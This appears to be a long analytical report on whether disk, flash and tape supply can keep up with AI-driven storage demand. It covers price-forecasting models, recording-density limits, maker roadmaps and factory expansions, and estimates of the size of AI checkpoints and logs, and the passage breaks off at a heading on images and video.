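A better forecast includes a margin of error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the cost moves by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock, and the shocks add up. If *K* is the typical size of a shock and the forecaster has *m* past yearly changes to work from, the typical error after *t* years is

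*K* × √(*t* + *t*²/*m*).

Inside the root, *t* accounts for the build-up of future shocks, and *t*²/*m* accounts for uncertainty about the true drift. The paper's estimates for hard disks, based on 20 years of prices, are a drift of −0.58, equivalent to a fall of 44% a year, and a *K* of 0.32.

Applied to the 2010 average of $100 a terabyte, the model gives a forecast of about 30 cents a terabyte for 2020, with a typical error of a factor of 3.5 either way. The actual price was about $19, some 60 times the forecast and more than three typical errors away.

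One failure doesn't refute Farmer and Lafond's method. They tested it on 53 technologies and found that trends did break, but the breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Disks also attract attention partly because their trend broke. But in the same data, the technologies that improved fastest were generally the most volatile, which is a reason to distrust any forecast of very rapid price decline.

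Another approach ties cost to production instead of time. Under Wright's law, from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacture, cost falls by a constant percentage every time cumulative production doubles, as makers learn from experience. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates an exponent of −0.911 for hard disks, so the price fell by 47% with each doubling. For most products, the paper finds that Wright's law predicts little better than a time trend, because production usually grows at a steady rate and experience therefore rises with time.

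For disks, the predictions of Wright's law and the time trend diverged after 2010, when growth in shipments slowed. On IBM's figures, and assuming that makers had shipped about 200 exabytes before 2008, cumulative shipments grew about sixteenfold from 2010 to 2025. Starting from $100 a terabyte in 2010, Wright's law predicts a price of about $8 in 2025, and the time trend predicts about 2 cents. The actual price was $15. Learning through volume therefore accounts for much of the slowdown in price falls, though a forecaster in 2010 would have needed to know future shipments to use Wright's law. Lafond and colleagues also warn that causation can run the other way, because people buy more when prices fall. Slower price falls may therefore have held back shipments too.

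Both methods use prices as a stand-in for costs, but prices can also change because profit margins change. Rosenthal and colleagues report that Seagate's margin rose from about 3% before the Thai floods to 37% afterwards. If its costs had stayed the same, that change would have raised prices by 54%. Flash prices also swung too much and too quickly in 2023 and 2024 for manufacturing costs to be the main cause.

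In a shortage, extra demand raises prices, but Wright's law predicts that it lowers them. If a surge in AI demand made disk shipments grow by 30% in 2026 instead of 12%, cumulative production would rise slightly faster, and the law would predict a price fall of about 12% instead of 10 or 11%. That may prove right over a decade, if makers build the capacity, but the law doesn't predict what buyers pay while they compete for the output of existing factories.

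## Physical limits and technology roadmaps

Rising areal density has done the most to make storage cheaper. Lauhoff and Shahidi track density using the densest product on sale in each medium. In the table, "price fall from density alone" is how fast the price per terabyte would have fallen if the price per square inch of the medium had stayed constant.

| | Flash | Disk | Tape |
|---|---|---|---|
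| Density in 2025 (gigabits per square inch) | 18,600 | 2,130 | 20 |
| Yearly growth in density, 2012–2025 | 31% | 8.5% | 19% |
| Years to double at that rate | 2.6 | 8.5 | 4 |
| Yearly price fall from density alone | 24% | 8% | 16% |
| Actual yearly price fall per terabyte | 17% | 13% | 14% |

Flash prices fell more slowly than density rose because each square inch of chip became about 9% more expensive every year. Disk density grew by far the slowest, and disks hold most of the data. *Hard Disk Unexpectedly Not Dead* (2025), another post by David Rosenthal on DSHR's Blog, cites Western Digital's estimate that disks make up 81% of installed data centre capacity. Whether bulk storage can keep up with AI demand therefore depends heavily on whether disks can start improving faster again.

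### Why disks are hard to shrink

A disk stores each bit in a patch of magnetic grains, tiny crystals each magnetized in one of two directions. *Mass Capacity Storage in an AI Era* (Trantham, 2026), a talk by a Seagate engineer, gives the patch size as 803 by 80 nanometres on a late-1990s disk. At three terabits per square inch, about 40% denser than the best disks of 2025, the patch would measure 21 by 10 nanometres.

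Makers can't simply shrink the patch, because three requirements conflict. Lantz (2023), in *The Future of Archival Storage*, a talk by the head of IBM's tape research, calls this the "trilemma" of magnetic media. The reading head senses the combined field of all the grains in a patch. If there are only a few, the random differences between them make the signal noisy, so smaller bits need smaller grains. But heat constantly jostles the grains, and small ones flip more easily. A standard formula gives the average time before heat reverses a grain:

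*t* = *t*₀ × exp(*KV* / *kT*)

Here *V* is the grain's volume, *K* measures how strongly its material resists reversal, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the absolute temperature and *t*₀ is about a billionth of a second. If *KV*/*kT* is 40, a grain keeps its magnetization for about seven years. Halving the grain's volume reduces the ratio to 20 and the time to about half a second.

A material with twice the *K* would restore the seven years. However, the magnetic field needed to write a bit rises with *K*, and Lantz reports that write heads have reached the strongest fields that known materials can produce. A maker that wants smaller grains therefore has to accept data that fade or bits that the head can't write.

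### How heat helps

Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) gets around this by lowering *K* only during writing. According to heise online's *Seagate Mozaic 4+*, a laser heats the disk surface to more than 400 °C just before the head writes. At that temperature, a modest field can set the grains' magnetic direction, which they hold once the spot cools and *K* recovers. Makers can therefore use an iron-platinum alloy that would be too hard to write to when cold.

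This is difficult to do reliably for years. The laser light passes through a near-field transducer, a metal part that focuses it onto a spot far smaller than the light's wavelength. Tom's Hardware's *High-capacity HDD roadmap* (2026) lists transducers that wore out, low factory yields and alloy that degraded under repeated heating among the causes of Seagate's repeated delays. HAMR also needs glass platters, since aluminium can deform in the heat.

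HAMR postpones the limit but does not remove it. Trantham explains that very small grains lose some of their magnetic strength and vary more in the temperature at which they become writable. The reading head has to shrink as well, and thermal noise obscures the signal in a very small sensor. The head must also fly closer to the disk, which requires a smoother surface and a thinner film of lubricant.

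Other makers have extended older methods. Toshiba uses microwaves instead of heat to make writing easier, and WD uses ePMR, an electrically assisted version of conventional recording. All three makers also sell drives with shingled recording, which overlaps the tracks like roof tiles. StorageNewsletter (2026) puts the gain from shingling at 10 to 20%, but a shingled drive has to rewrite neighbouring tracks when it changes data.

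Makers have also added platters, which raises capacity without raising density. Lantz says drives could hold only about five until makers filled them with helium, which causes less turbulence than air and so allows thinner platters packed closer together. WD now fits eleven in a drive. But each platter needs its own pair of heads, and platters and heads make up most of the cost of a large drive. Adding platters therefore lowers the cost per terabyte much less than raising density does.

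### The roadmaps to 100 terabytes

All three disk makers expect to sell drives of about 100 terabytes. The table draws on Tom's Hardware and on announcements by Seagate (2026) and WD. Its entries for Toshiba's later drives come from *Toshiba to double HDD production capacity as 30TB-class loom* (Shilov, 2026).

| Maker | Largest drive, 2026 | Next steps | About 100 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | 44 TB, HAMR | 50 TB in 2028, 60 TB by 2029–2030, over 80 TB in 2031 | early 2030s |
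| WD | 40 TB, ePMR | HAMR in volume in 2027, 60 TB in 2028 or 2029 | 2029 |
| Toshiba | 28 TB, with 30–34 TB samples | about 40 TB around 2027, then 65 TB | 2030 or later |

WD's date looks the most ambitious. To go from 40 to 100 terabytes in three years, capacity would have to grow 36% a year. Part of that would come from WD's plan to fit up to 14 platters in a drive, but each platter would still have to hold 25% more every year, about three times as fast as disk density grew from 2012 to 2025. WD has also yet to ship HAMR drives in volume. 鲍's *西部数据电话会*, a Chinese account of WD's October 2026 earnings call, reports that WD expects to start in the first half of 2027.

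Under Seagate's plan, the capacity of its largest drive would grow by only about 7% a year until 2028, and then by 17% a year to reach 80 terabytes in 2031. Because Seagate is staying with ten platters, a 100-terabyte drive needs 10 terabytes per platter. Trantham's ideas for reaching that level include recording more than two states in each spot and arranging the grains in a regular pattern, though he notes that there is still no low-cost way to manufacture the patterned grains. These are research projects, so the last step on the roadmap is much less certain than the next one.

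There are reasons to expect disk density to grow somewhat faster. Rosenthal argues that new technologies usually improve fastest when they are young, so HAMR should help. *希捷电话会* (鲍, 2026), which covers Seagate's October 2026 earnings call, reports that the move from 4 to 5 terabytes a platter is going better than Seagate expected.

The roadmaps matter more than usual because Seagate and WD both say they will meet demand with denser drives rather than more drives. Seagate told investors that its planned spending can support growth of about 25% a year in the exabytes it ships to data centres. If the number of drives stays flat, the average capacity per drive has to grow by 25% a year. Until 2028, most of that growth would have to come from customers switching from smaller drives to the 44-terabyte model, which can continue only until the average drive holds as much as the largest. A delay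 of a year or two in the next generation would then reduce the world's supply of storage, because neither company plans extra production lines to make up for it.

Denser disks also aren't necessarily cheaper per terabyte. In 2023 Lantz expected HAMR to raise density by 15 to 20% a year but the cost per terabyte to fall more slowly. At Seagate's October call, an analyst noted that the annual decline in the company's cost per terabyte had slowed from 15% to a mid-single-digit percentage. Seagate's finance chief blamed suppliers' higher prices for parts. WD's finance chief said the company would not discount HAMR drives, so buyers may not see the savings even where costs fall.

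### Flash: layers and bits per cell

Flash makers used to raise density by shrinking cells. Eventually each cell held so few electrons that losing a handful could change the stored value. Makers then went back to larger cells and stacked them. They deposit many thin films on a silicon wafer, etch narrow holes through the whole stack, and form a cell wherever a hole crosses a layer. A chip with twice as many layers holds about twice as much data on the same area of wafer.

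Each layer adds cost, though. If the steps that a factory performs once per wafer cost as much as adding 100 layers, going from 100 layers to 200 cuts the cost of a bit by 25%. The next doubling cuts it by 17%, and the one after that by 10%. However many layers the stack has, a bit can never cost less than the cost of adding one layer divided by the number of bits in that layer. Real factories save less if taller stacks are harder to etch and more chips fail.

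Extra bits per cell bring diminishing gains too. Moving from one bit to two doubles the capacity, but Lantz puts the gains from adding a third, fourth and fifth bit at 50%, 33% and 25%. A five-bit cell needs 32 charge levels, twice as many as a four-bit cell. Cells slowly leak charge, and when the levels are closer together, less leakage is enough to make the chip misread a value.

Flash is nevertheless compact. StorageNewsletter reports SSDs of up to 122 terabytes, several times the capacity of the disks most data centres buy, but flash is much more expensive than disk. *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* describes a proposal by the storage researcher Ethan Miller for an all-flash archive with about half an exabyte in a single rack. At average 2025 prices, the flash for one rack would cost about $35 million, against $7.5 million for the same capacity on disk. Miller expects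 this gap to narrow because makers will replace their equipment less often once they can no longer add layers or shrink cells. Flash from factories that have already paid for themselves could then get cheaper without getting denser.

### Could memory use up the world's silicon?

*Nucleic acid memory* (Zhirnov et al., 2016) estimated that storing the world's data on flash in 2040 would take 10 to 100 times the expected supply of chip-grade silicon. The Semiconductor Research Corporation, an American industry consortium, repeated the warning in its *Decadal Plan for Semiconductors* (2021). Zhirnov works for the consortium, so the two statements are not independent. The 2016 paper also argued for DNA storage as an alternative.

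The argument needs four premises:

- Demand for storage keeps growing exponentially.
- The supply of wafers grows much more slowly.
- The data go on flash, and not on disk or tape.
- A given amount of silicon does not come to hold many times more data.

The last premise is the weakest. At IBM's average growth rate, flash density rose about elevenfold between 2016 and 2025. If the estimate assumed chips like those of 2016, this increase alone would close a tenfold gap.

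A rough calculation shows how much depends on density. Makers shipped about 1,000 exabytes of flash in 2025. At the highest density on sale, that would take up 430 million square inches of silicon, or 3.5% of the roughly 12.3 billion square inches of wafers that the trade association SEMI counted as shipped in 2024. The true share is higher, since most flash is less dense and factories lose part of every wafer. The table assumes a 10% share, flash shipments that keep growing by 32% a year, as they did from 2012 to 2025, and no growth in wafer output.

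| Yearly growth in flash density from 2025 | Share of today's wafer output that flash would need in 2040 |
|---|---|
| 31%, as in 2012–2025 | 11% |
| 20% | 42% |
| 13% | about 100% |
| None | 640% |

If density keeps growing at its past rate, there will be enough silicon. If density growth drops to 13% a year, flash alone would need every wafer now produced. Such a slowdown is plausible because Lantz expected flash's recent gains to be hard to sustain, and Rosenthal expects stacking to reach a limit.

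But the extrapolation is inconsistent at that point. Shipments grew that fast while prices were falling, and prices fell mainly because density increased. If density stopped growing and flash stayed at $70 a terabyte, the shipments projected for 2040 would cost $4.5 trillion a year, about 64 times what buyers spent on flash in 2025. Buyers would instead purchase much less flash, keep more data on disk and tape, or delete data. Wafer makers could also expand, since silicon is one of the most common elements on Earth and supply is limited by the number of plants that refine it. The argument therefore suggests only that flash could stop getting cheaper well before 2040. The world is unlikely to run out of silicon for it.

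### Why tape has room to shrink

Tape stores about a hundredth as much per square inch as disk. A cartridge makes up for this with surface area, since it holds roughly a kilometre of half-inch tape. Lantz gives the size of a bit on LTO-9 tape as 1,150 by 47 nanometres, compared with about 44 by 13 on a 2022 hard disk. Tape makers are therefore far from the density at which heat starts to erase data, and they can use heads and signal processing that disk makers have already developed.

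The main obstacle for tape is mechanical. A tape is flexible and wanders sideways as it runs past the head, so each track has to be wide enough for the reader to stay on it. In 2020 IBM used this rule for the width of a track:

track width = 2√2 × 3σ + reader width

Here σ is the typical sideways error. The rule allows three times that error on each side of the reader, and the √2 covers errors in both writing and reading. IBM held σ to 3.2 nanometres and used a 29-nanometre-wide reader made for hard disks, so tracks could be 56 nanometres wide. This gave a density of 317 gigabits per square inch, enough for a 580-terabyte cartridge. A reader that narrow picks up a weak signal, which IBM offset with smaller magnetic particles, a smoother tape and better error correction.

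Tape products have improved more slowly than the industry's roadmap planned. Lantz cites a plan for density to grow by 34% a year, but the average from 2012 to 2025 was 19%, and from LTO-9 in 2021 to LTO-10 in 2025 it was about 14%. Makers have also gained some capacity by fitting more tape into each cartridge. ITPro's *Magnetic tape is going strong in the age of AI* (2025) describes a 40-terabyte LTO-10 cartridge that does this with a new, thinner base film made of aramid.

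Tape bits can still get smaller, but physics does not determine how quickly they will. A tape maker has to recover the cost of each new generation from a small market, and it has little need to develop new generations faster than its customers require.

### From laboratory to product

Storage densities achieved in laboratories can take more than a decade to reach products, as a chart in the 2025 talk by Lauhoff and Shahidi shows. As DSHR's Blog describes it, researchers demonstrated the current density of tape in 2006, and makers shipped it in 2022. Researchers demonstrated the current density of disks in 2012. IBM's 2020 result, the 580-terabyte cartridge, would reach customers in about 2041 at tape's average growth rate, or in about 2034 at the roadmap's rate.

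The lag also depends on which demonstration marks its start. Rosenthal gives 23 years for HAMR in DSHR's Blog but 14 years in *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026*, presumably because he counted from different experiments.

A successful demonstration proves that a head can write and read bits of a certain size with few enough errors to correct. This shows that physics allows the density, which makes tape's roadmap more believable than the sales record alone would. But researchers can choose their best head and piece of tape and run them for a short time under gentle conditions, while a factory has to make millions of heads that all work and last for years in a warm rack.

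A demonstration is even weaker evidence about cost, because researchers don't need to make a profit on each bit. It also doesn't show how many exabytes a factory could produce. Pessimistic forecasts about cost can be wrong too. Lantz's slides from 2023 record a view that WD's HAMR "probably will never be cost competitive", but two large cloud companies are now testing WD's HAMR drives.

### Glass, ceramic and DNA

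Several companies want to replace tape with materials that last for centuries. They usually emphasise density and lifespan in their announcements. Rosenthal thinks large archives care more about write speed, and then about cost per byte. An archive writes everything it keeps but reads very little of it back, so a medium that is slow to write is of little use however long it lasts.

A laser stores data in glass by firing extremely short pulses that leave tiny marks at many depths. In 2023 the fastest writing speed Lantz could find was 8 kilobytes a second. At that speed, filling a 76-gigabyte piece of glass would take about 110 days. In February 2026 Microsoft's Project Silica team reported in *Nature* a speed of 25.6 megabits (3.2 megabytes) a second for each laser beam and a capacity of 4.8 terabytes in a square of glass 12 centimetres wide.

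That is 400 times as fast as the earlier figure, but one beam would still need 17 days to fill the square. An LTO-10 tape drive writes as fast as 125 such beams. Writing an exabyte in a year would take about 10,000 beams running continuously, or 80 tape drives. Lantz estimated that a suitable laser costs about $100,000. If every beam needed its own laser and each laser lasted ten years, the lasers alone would add about $100 per terabyte, while an LTO-10 cartridge costs about $10 per terabyte. Glass could become competitive if lasers got much cheaper or if one laser could supply many beams, and neither seems to require new physics.

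Ceramic storage uses a very thin ceramic coating on a sheet of glass. According to APTrust, a consortium of American research libraries, a 2024 National Academies report describes the medium as extremely durable and says owners might never need to copy the data to new media. Cerabyte, the company developing it, has aimed for a first rack that holds a petabyte and writes 100 megabytes a second. At that speed, a quarter of one tape drive's, filling the rack would take almost four months. Ceramic looks closer than glass to a usable speed, but these figures are a developer's targets. A price per terabyte from a paying customer would be much better evidence.

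DNA storage is much further away. Chemists encode the data as a sequence of DNA's four bases, build the molecules, and later read them with the machines that biologists use for genomes. APTrust puts the cost at more than $100,000 a gigabyte, or $100 million a terabyte, which is at least ten million times the price of tape. Lantz estimated that the cost of writing DNA has historically fallen by about 13.5% a year. At that rate, DNA would take more than a century to match tape, even if tape never got cheaper. Gradual improvement won't be enough, so DNA storage needs a new and far cheaper way to write data.

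In a widely reported 2025 experiment, researchers in Shenzhen attached DNA to a plastic tape that could in principle hold 375 petabytes in a cartridge. They stored 156.6 kilobytes and took two and a half hours to recover the data. The tape made it easier to find a file, but Rosenthal points out that it did not reduce the cost of making the DNA, which the team agreed was still very high.

Lauhoff and Shahidi conclude that no viable alternative to tape, disk and flash will emerge within ten years. They work in IBM's tape business, so they have an interest in saying so. According to APTrust's summary, the National Academies report predicts that glass storage will be more widely available by the early 2030s and could be cheap at scale. These views are partly compatible, because Microsoft could sell glass storage to some national archives in 2032 without adding enough capacity to affect world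 supply.

IBM's forecast seems right about volume, and Rosenthal, who doesn't sell tape, reaches much the same view from the economics. By his figures, tape has only 7% of the storage market, too little to repay the huge investment a rival would need over many years. The forecast is less secure for glass than for DNA, because glass writing became much faster in five years. Even if they succeed, glass and ceramic would compete with tape to store data that people rarely read. They would help an AI developer short of disk or flash only by storing data that it could already have moved to tape.

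## Shipments and factory capacity

If no new medium matters much for the next ten years, AI developers will have to manage with what disk, flash and tape factories can make. Lauhoff and Shahidi put their output at:

| | Disk | Flash, all chips | Tape, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest yearly shipments | about 1,645 EB (2025) | about 1,000 EB (2025) | 177 EB (2024) |
| Yearly growth since 2012 | 12% | 32% | 11% |

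Without compression, the tape total is about 71 exabytes, only 4% of the disk total.

The flash total is much larger than the supply of SSDs because it includes chips for phones and memory cards. According to DSHR's Blog, SSD shipments held only about 30% as many bits as disk shipments. If that ratio held in 2025, SSDs used about 490 exabytes, or half of all flash, and some of those SSDs went into laptops. The other half still matters to data centres because makers can shift production from phone chips to SSDs when data centres pay more.

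Growth in flash shipments has also slowed a lot. Lauhoff and Decad's revenue and price figures imply that makers shipped about 600 exabytes in 2021 and 780 in 2023. That is growth of about 14% a year, less than half the long-run rate.

### Disk shipments since 2018

| Year | Disk shipments (EB) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 740 | trend estimate |
| 2019 | 830 | trend estimate |
| 2020 | 930 | trend estimate |
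| 2021 | 1,050 | trend estimate |
| 2022 | 1,170 | trend estimate |
| 2023 | 890 | Horizon Technology's growth rate |
| 2024 | 1,320 | Horizon Technology |
| 2025 | 1,645 | Lauhoff and Shahidi |

Horizon Technology, which deals in data centre disks, reports that shipments rose by 49% in 2024, and the 2023 figure is worked back from that growth. The trend estimates start from the 375 exabytes implied by 2012 revenue and prices and grow by 12% a year, so they are smoother than real shipments were. Horizon says the number of drives sold almost halved in 2022, so the true figure for 2021 was probably well above 1,050 exabytes.

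Disk shipments grew by about 36% a year from 2023 to 2025. Much of this was probably recovery from the 2022 and 2023 slump, as makers used production lines that had been partly idle, so they may not be able to repeat that growth. By October 2025, production was limiting shipments. In Blocks and Files' *Seagate profits surge as cloud giants snap up HAMR drives*, the analyst Matt Bryson says Seagate saw no chance of supply meeting demand over the next four quarters. Shipments were therefore limited mostly by demand in 2023 but were closer to makers' maximum output in 2025.

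Output has risen further since. WD shipped 248 exabytes from July to September 2026, 22% more than a year earlier, according to 鲍's account of its earnings call. 鲍 reports that Seagate shipped 220 exabytes in the same quarter, 90% of it for data centres. Toshiba, the only other large disk maker, has just over a tenth of the market by capacity. Together, the three companies were therefore shipping about 520 exabytes a quarter, or roughly 2.1 zettabytes a year.

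### Estimating the installed base from shipments

Shipments offer a rough check on IDC's installed base. If every device lasts exactly five years, the installed base at the end of 2025 is whatever makers shipped from 2021 to 2025:

- Disk: 1,050 + 1,170 + 890 + 1,320 + 1,645, or about 6.1 zettabytes.
- Flash: about 4.0 zettabytes, filling in 2022 and 2024 from the years on either side.
- Tape: about 0.3 zettabytes without compression.

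The total is 10.4 zettabytes, close to the "little over 10" that Toshiba's Rainer Kaese attributes to IDC for 2025. This seems to support the view that Kaese meant the installed base, not the data stored on it.

IDC's earlier figure, however, suggests that Kaese's figure is the amount of data stored. IDC put the installed base in 2021 at 7.9 zettabytes. Shipments from 2017 to 2021 add up to about 6.2 zettabytes, and it takes about seven years of shipments to reach 7.9. Seven years of shipments up to 2025 come to about 13 zettabytes, so the world's storage would be about three-quarters full.

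The second reading seems more likely, because the first would mean that owners began scrapping devices sooner just as new ones became scarce. But IDC may have changed its method, and a single service life is a crude assumption, since many phones are replaced within a few years while a tape archive may keep its cartridges much longer. If the half of flash outside SSDs lasted only three years, the five-year total would fall by about 0.6 zettabytes. The total would rise again if actual disk shipments in 2021 were higher than the figure used.

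### Disk makers add terabytes, not drives

WD and Seagate are relying on denser drives for growth. Quartr's *Western Digital (WDC) 2026 Evercore Global TMT Conference summary* (2026) reports that WD sees no need to increase the number of drives it can make. Its drives averaged 23 terabytes at the time, and its new models held up to 44. If the average grows 25% a year, it will reach 44 terabytes in about three years.

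This approach is cheap. WD normally spends 4 to 6% of its revenue on equipment and buildings, or roughly $0.7 to $1 billion a year at its latest quarterly revenue. It told investors in October 2026 that it would spend slightly more than that share for two years, on recording heads, platters and factory automation. Customers are moving to the larger drives quickly. WD expected its newest range, with up to 40 terabytes a drive, to make up half its nearline shipments by early 2027.

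Seagate's HAMR drives take longer to make, so it is buying extra tools to keep the number of drives it produces steady. Its chief executive, Dave Mosley, said customers had already reserved anything it could make beyond its plan. He also argued that a rival couldn't add meaningful capacity just by installing a few machines, because disks require so much research and specialised technology.

Toshiba is building more production lines. Evertiq's *Toshiba to double HDD capacity for AI data centres* (2026), citing Nikkei, reports that Toshiba will spend about 60 billion yen ($380 million) in the Philippines to double its production capacity for data centre disks between 2025 and fiscal 2027. The plant will also make products that raise the capacity of each drive by up to 40%. If the doubling is measured in exabytes, Toshiba could achieve it with only about 43% more drives, provided each held 40%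 more data.

Toshiba shipped around 170 exabytes in 2025, so doubling its total output would add about 10% to that year's world total. That is less than half of what WD and Seagate would add by growing 25% in one year. If Toshiba doubled its output over two years while the other two grew by 25% a year, its market share would rise to only about 13%, well short of the 30% it wants.

### Flash makers need factories

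Flash makers can also store more data on the wafers they produce by converting existing factories to make chips with more layers. A plant that moved from 218 layers to 321 would fit about 47% more data on each wafer if nothing else changed. SK hynix, the South Korean memory maker, planned to convert more than half of its domestic flash capacity to 321 layers by the end of 2026. Factories lose some output during conversion while engineers replace tools and get the new process working.

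Making more wafers requires more clean room, the dust-free space where chips are made, which takes years to add. Builders finished Kioxia's second plant at Kitakami, Japan, in July 2024, according to TechPowerUp. The plant began operating in September 2025, and Kioxia and Sandisk (2025) expected meaningful flash output only from the first half of 2026, nearly two years after the building was finished.

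Flash also competes with DRAM, the working memory that computers use while they run. AI chips need a lot of it in the form of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is DRAM stacked in layers and placed beside the processor. Samsung, SK hynix and the American company Micron make both flash and DRAM, so they have to decide how to divide money and clean-room space between them.

AI demand can slow the growth of flash supply even while it increases demand for flash, because chipmakers can use new factory space for DRAM instead. SK hynix first announced its M15X plant as an extension of M15, a plant that makes flash, as TechPowerUp reported. In April 2024 the company assigned the new building to DRAM, including HBM, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Invests 20 Trillion Won in Next-Generation DRAM Production*. SK hynix's next large investment also favored DRAM. Song (2026) reports that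 a plant for DRAM and HBM will get 35.2 trillion won and a flash plant 19.1 trillion, about 35% of the total.

Kioxia and its American partner Sandisk don't face this choice, since they specialise in flash.

### Tape is too small to take much of the load

Tape makers can increase output by coating more film or by fitting more data into each cartridge. An LTO-10 cartridge holds up to 40 terabytes, compared with 18 for LTO-9, but customers have to buy new tape drives to use it. Tape shipments, measured by compressed capacity, rose by 15% in 2024.

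Even so, tape could not quickly replace much disk. If customers moved 5% of 2025's disk purchases to tape, they would need an extra 82 exabytes of tape, more than the tape industry shipped in 2024, measured by uncompressed capacity.

### What concentration does to supply

Three companies make nearly all hard disks. From July to September 2026, WD shipped about 48% of hard disk capacity, Seagate 42% and Toshiba the rest. Two Japanese companies, Fujifilm and Sony, supply the tape for LTO cartridges.

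Six large companies make flash: Samsung, SK hynix (which owns the American company Solidigm), Kioxia, Sandisk, Micron and China's Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC). Samsung shipped 24% of flash bits in the third quarter of 2026, SK hynix 21% and YMTC 16%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint cited in *中 YMTC, 낸드 물량서 'SK하이닉스' 앞지르나…'청주 19조'로 맞선다* (권, 2026).

Because so few companies make hard drives, a problem at one of them can affect buyers everywhere. A delay to WD's next drives, for example, would slow the growth of almost half of the world's disk supply.

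Concentration also weakens the incentive to expand. Suppose that every 1% of extra supply lowers the price by 2%, and that a disk maker adds lines that raise world output by 5%, so the price falls by 10%. If WD added the lines, it would sell about 10% more terabytes, but its revenue would fall slightly even before it paid for them. If Toshiba did, it would sell 50% more and its revenue would rise by 35%. A large maker can therefore have less reason to expand even without collusion. This fits what the makers are doing, although WD and Seagate say instead that denser drives are the cheapest way to serve customers.

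The example depends on the assumed fall in price. If demand were so strong that extra drives didn't lower prices at all, every maker would gain by adding production lines. But lines take time to build, and a maker can't be sure demand will still be that strong when the new ones are ready.

The largest flash maker has only a quarter of the market, so each maker has more to gain from expanding and bears less of the resulting fall in price. This is probably one reason flash prices have swung so much more than disk prices.

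Long-term supply agreements reduce the risk for manufacturers, but buyers without contracts have to compete for the remaining capacity, even if total output is growing. Counterpoint estimates that SK hynix's agreements cover at least half of its flash capacity from 2027 to 2028.

### Announced expansions

| Company | Plan | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Toshiba | double disk capacity in the Philippines | within fiscal 2027 |
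| WD | better heads, platters and automation, but no more drives | next two years |
| Seagate | tools to keep the number of drives steady | under way |
| YMTC | third and fourth flash plants in Wuhan | third in full operation in 2027 |
| SK hynix | M17 flash plant in Cheongju, South Korea | production in the first half of 2029 |
| Kioxia and Sandisk | third flash plant at Kitakami | operating in fiscal 2029 |
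| Solidigm | two flash plants in New York State | dropped in December 2026 |

The new Korean and Japanese plants will not affect supply before 2029. Evertiq (2026) reports that SK hynix will break ground on M17 in February 2027 and open the first clean room in December 2028, and that it chose Cheongju because it could build there fastest. The 19.1 trillion won is presumably only a first stage, since The Next Web's *SK Hynix will spend $51bn on a new NAND factory* gives the cost as 80 trillion won.

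Kioxia's plan is less firm. It has started preparing the site, but the construction schedule depends on the market and the investment depends on government support (Kioxia, 2026). *Kioxia to Build New Production Facility at Iwate Plant*, a Jiji Press report, puts the cost at about 1.8 trillion yen, shared with Sandisk. The facility is part of a larger programme worth over $31 billion through 2032, which *Kioxia and Sandisk bet $31 billion on NAND flash* (Evertiq, 2026) also describes as dependent on government support.

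Until then, much of the growth in flash will have to come from converted factories and from YMTC. YMTC's shipments grew by about 50% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and its market share rose from 12% to 16%. These figures imply that the whole flash market grew by only about 12% and that YMTC supplied nearly half of the increase. Both estimates are rough because Counterpoint rounds the shares.

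권 cites a forecast that YMTC's capacity will rise from about 200,000 wafers a month to 390,000 in 2028. Jie (2026) reports in *China’s YMTC projected to overtake SK hynix in NAND wafer input* that YMTC should pass SK hynix by the end of 2027, with a forecast of 666,000 wafers to SK hynix's 450,000 in the last quarter. YMTC may still ship fewer bits, since output also depends on how much data each wafer holds and how many chips work.

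American export controls make YMTC's expansion harder to predict. The company plans to buy up to 70% of the equipment for its fourth plant from Chinese suppliers, according to *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab* (Wang, 2026). That would protect the plant from further restrictions, but it is also meant to make chips with more than 300 layers, which may be difficult with newer and less proven tools. YMTC is also behind its Korean rivals in SSDs for AI servers, so its extra output may help AI developers mainly by supplying phones and PCs, letting other makers sell more to data centres.

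Export controls also contributed to the loss of the largest American project in the table. The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026) reports that Solidigm planned to spend about $45 billion on the two plants. Earnings from SK hynix's flash factory in Dalian, China, were meant to help pay for them, but American permission to send equipment to Dalian was delayed. One source also blamed a slowdown in the flash market. Prices fell in November 2026, and 凤凰网's *450亿美元投资归零，数千岗位泡汤，SK海力士子公司放弃美国建厂* (2026) cites a forecast of oversupply in 2027. Solidigm says it is still looking for a site elsewhere but has not settled on a plan.

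## Engineering estimates of what AI systems store

Disk makers shipped 1,645 exabytes in 2025, or about 52 terabytes every second. Multiplying the number of things an AI system saves by the size of each gives one estimate of how much of that AI could use. The text that models read and write takes up almost no room, but generated video could take up a noticeable amount. The temporary data that models keep while they work could come to a fraction of an exabyte or to more flash than the world makes.

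### Text, checkpoints and logs

Language models read and write tokens, which are pieces of text averaging about four characters, or four bytes. In a January 2026 keynote, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the AI chip maker NVIDIA, showed a simulation of a future model trained on 100 trillion tokens (transcript in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*). At four bytes each, that is 400 terabytes of text, which fits on fourteen 30 TB disks. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 45 trillion tokens for a recent model, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Those would fit on six disks, but some represent images, whose original files are larger.

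Training also produces checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's full state. GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, train a model in lockstep, so if one fails, they all stop and the developer restarts from the latest checkpoint. A common format uses 14 bytes per parameter: two for the working value, four for a more precise copy, and eight for two running averages that guide the next adjustment. A trillion-parameter model therefore needs 14 terabytes per checkpoint. A developer who saved one every 15 minutes for 90 days and kept all 8,640 would fill 0.12 exabytes.

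Developers have little reason to keep every checkpoint. In a personal essay, *The Storage Geometry of a 100,000-GPU Cluster*, Manish KL assumes they keep the latest five to ten. Ten 14-terabyte checkpoints take up only 140 terabytes. The essay gives a total of 16 to 32 petabytes for a smaller model with 3.2-terabyte checkpoints, but five to ten of those come to 16 to 32 terabytes, a thousand times less.

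Logs of what AI systems write are small too. NVIDIA estimates that the world uses more than 10 quadrillion tokens a year. Saving the text of 10 quadrillion tokens would take 0.04 exabytes, or about 1,300 disks. Logs with pictures are much larger. If AI agents saved a half-megabyte screenshot for every thousand tokens, the screenshots would fill 5 exabytes a year.

### Images, video and sensor data

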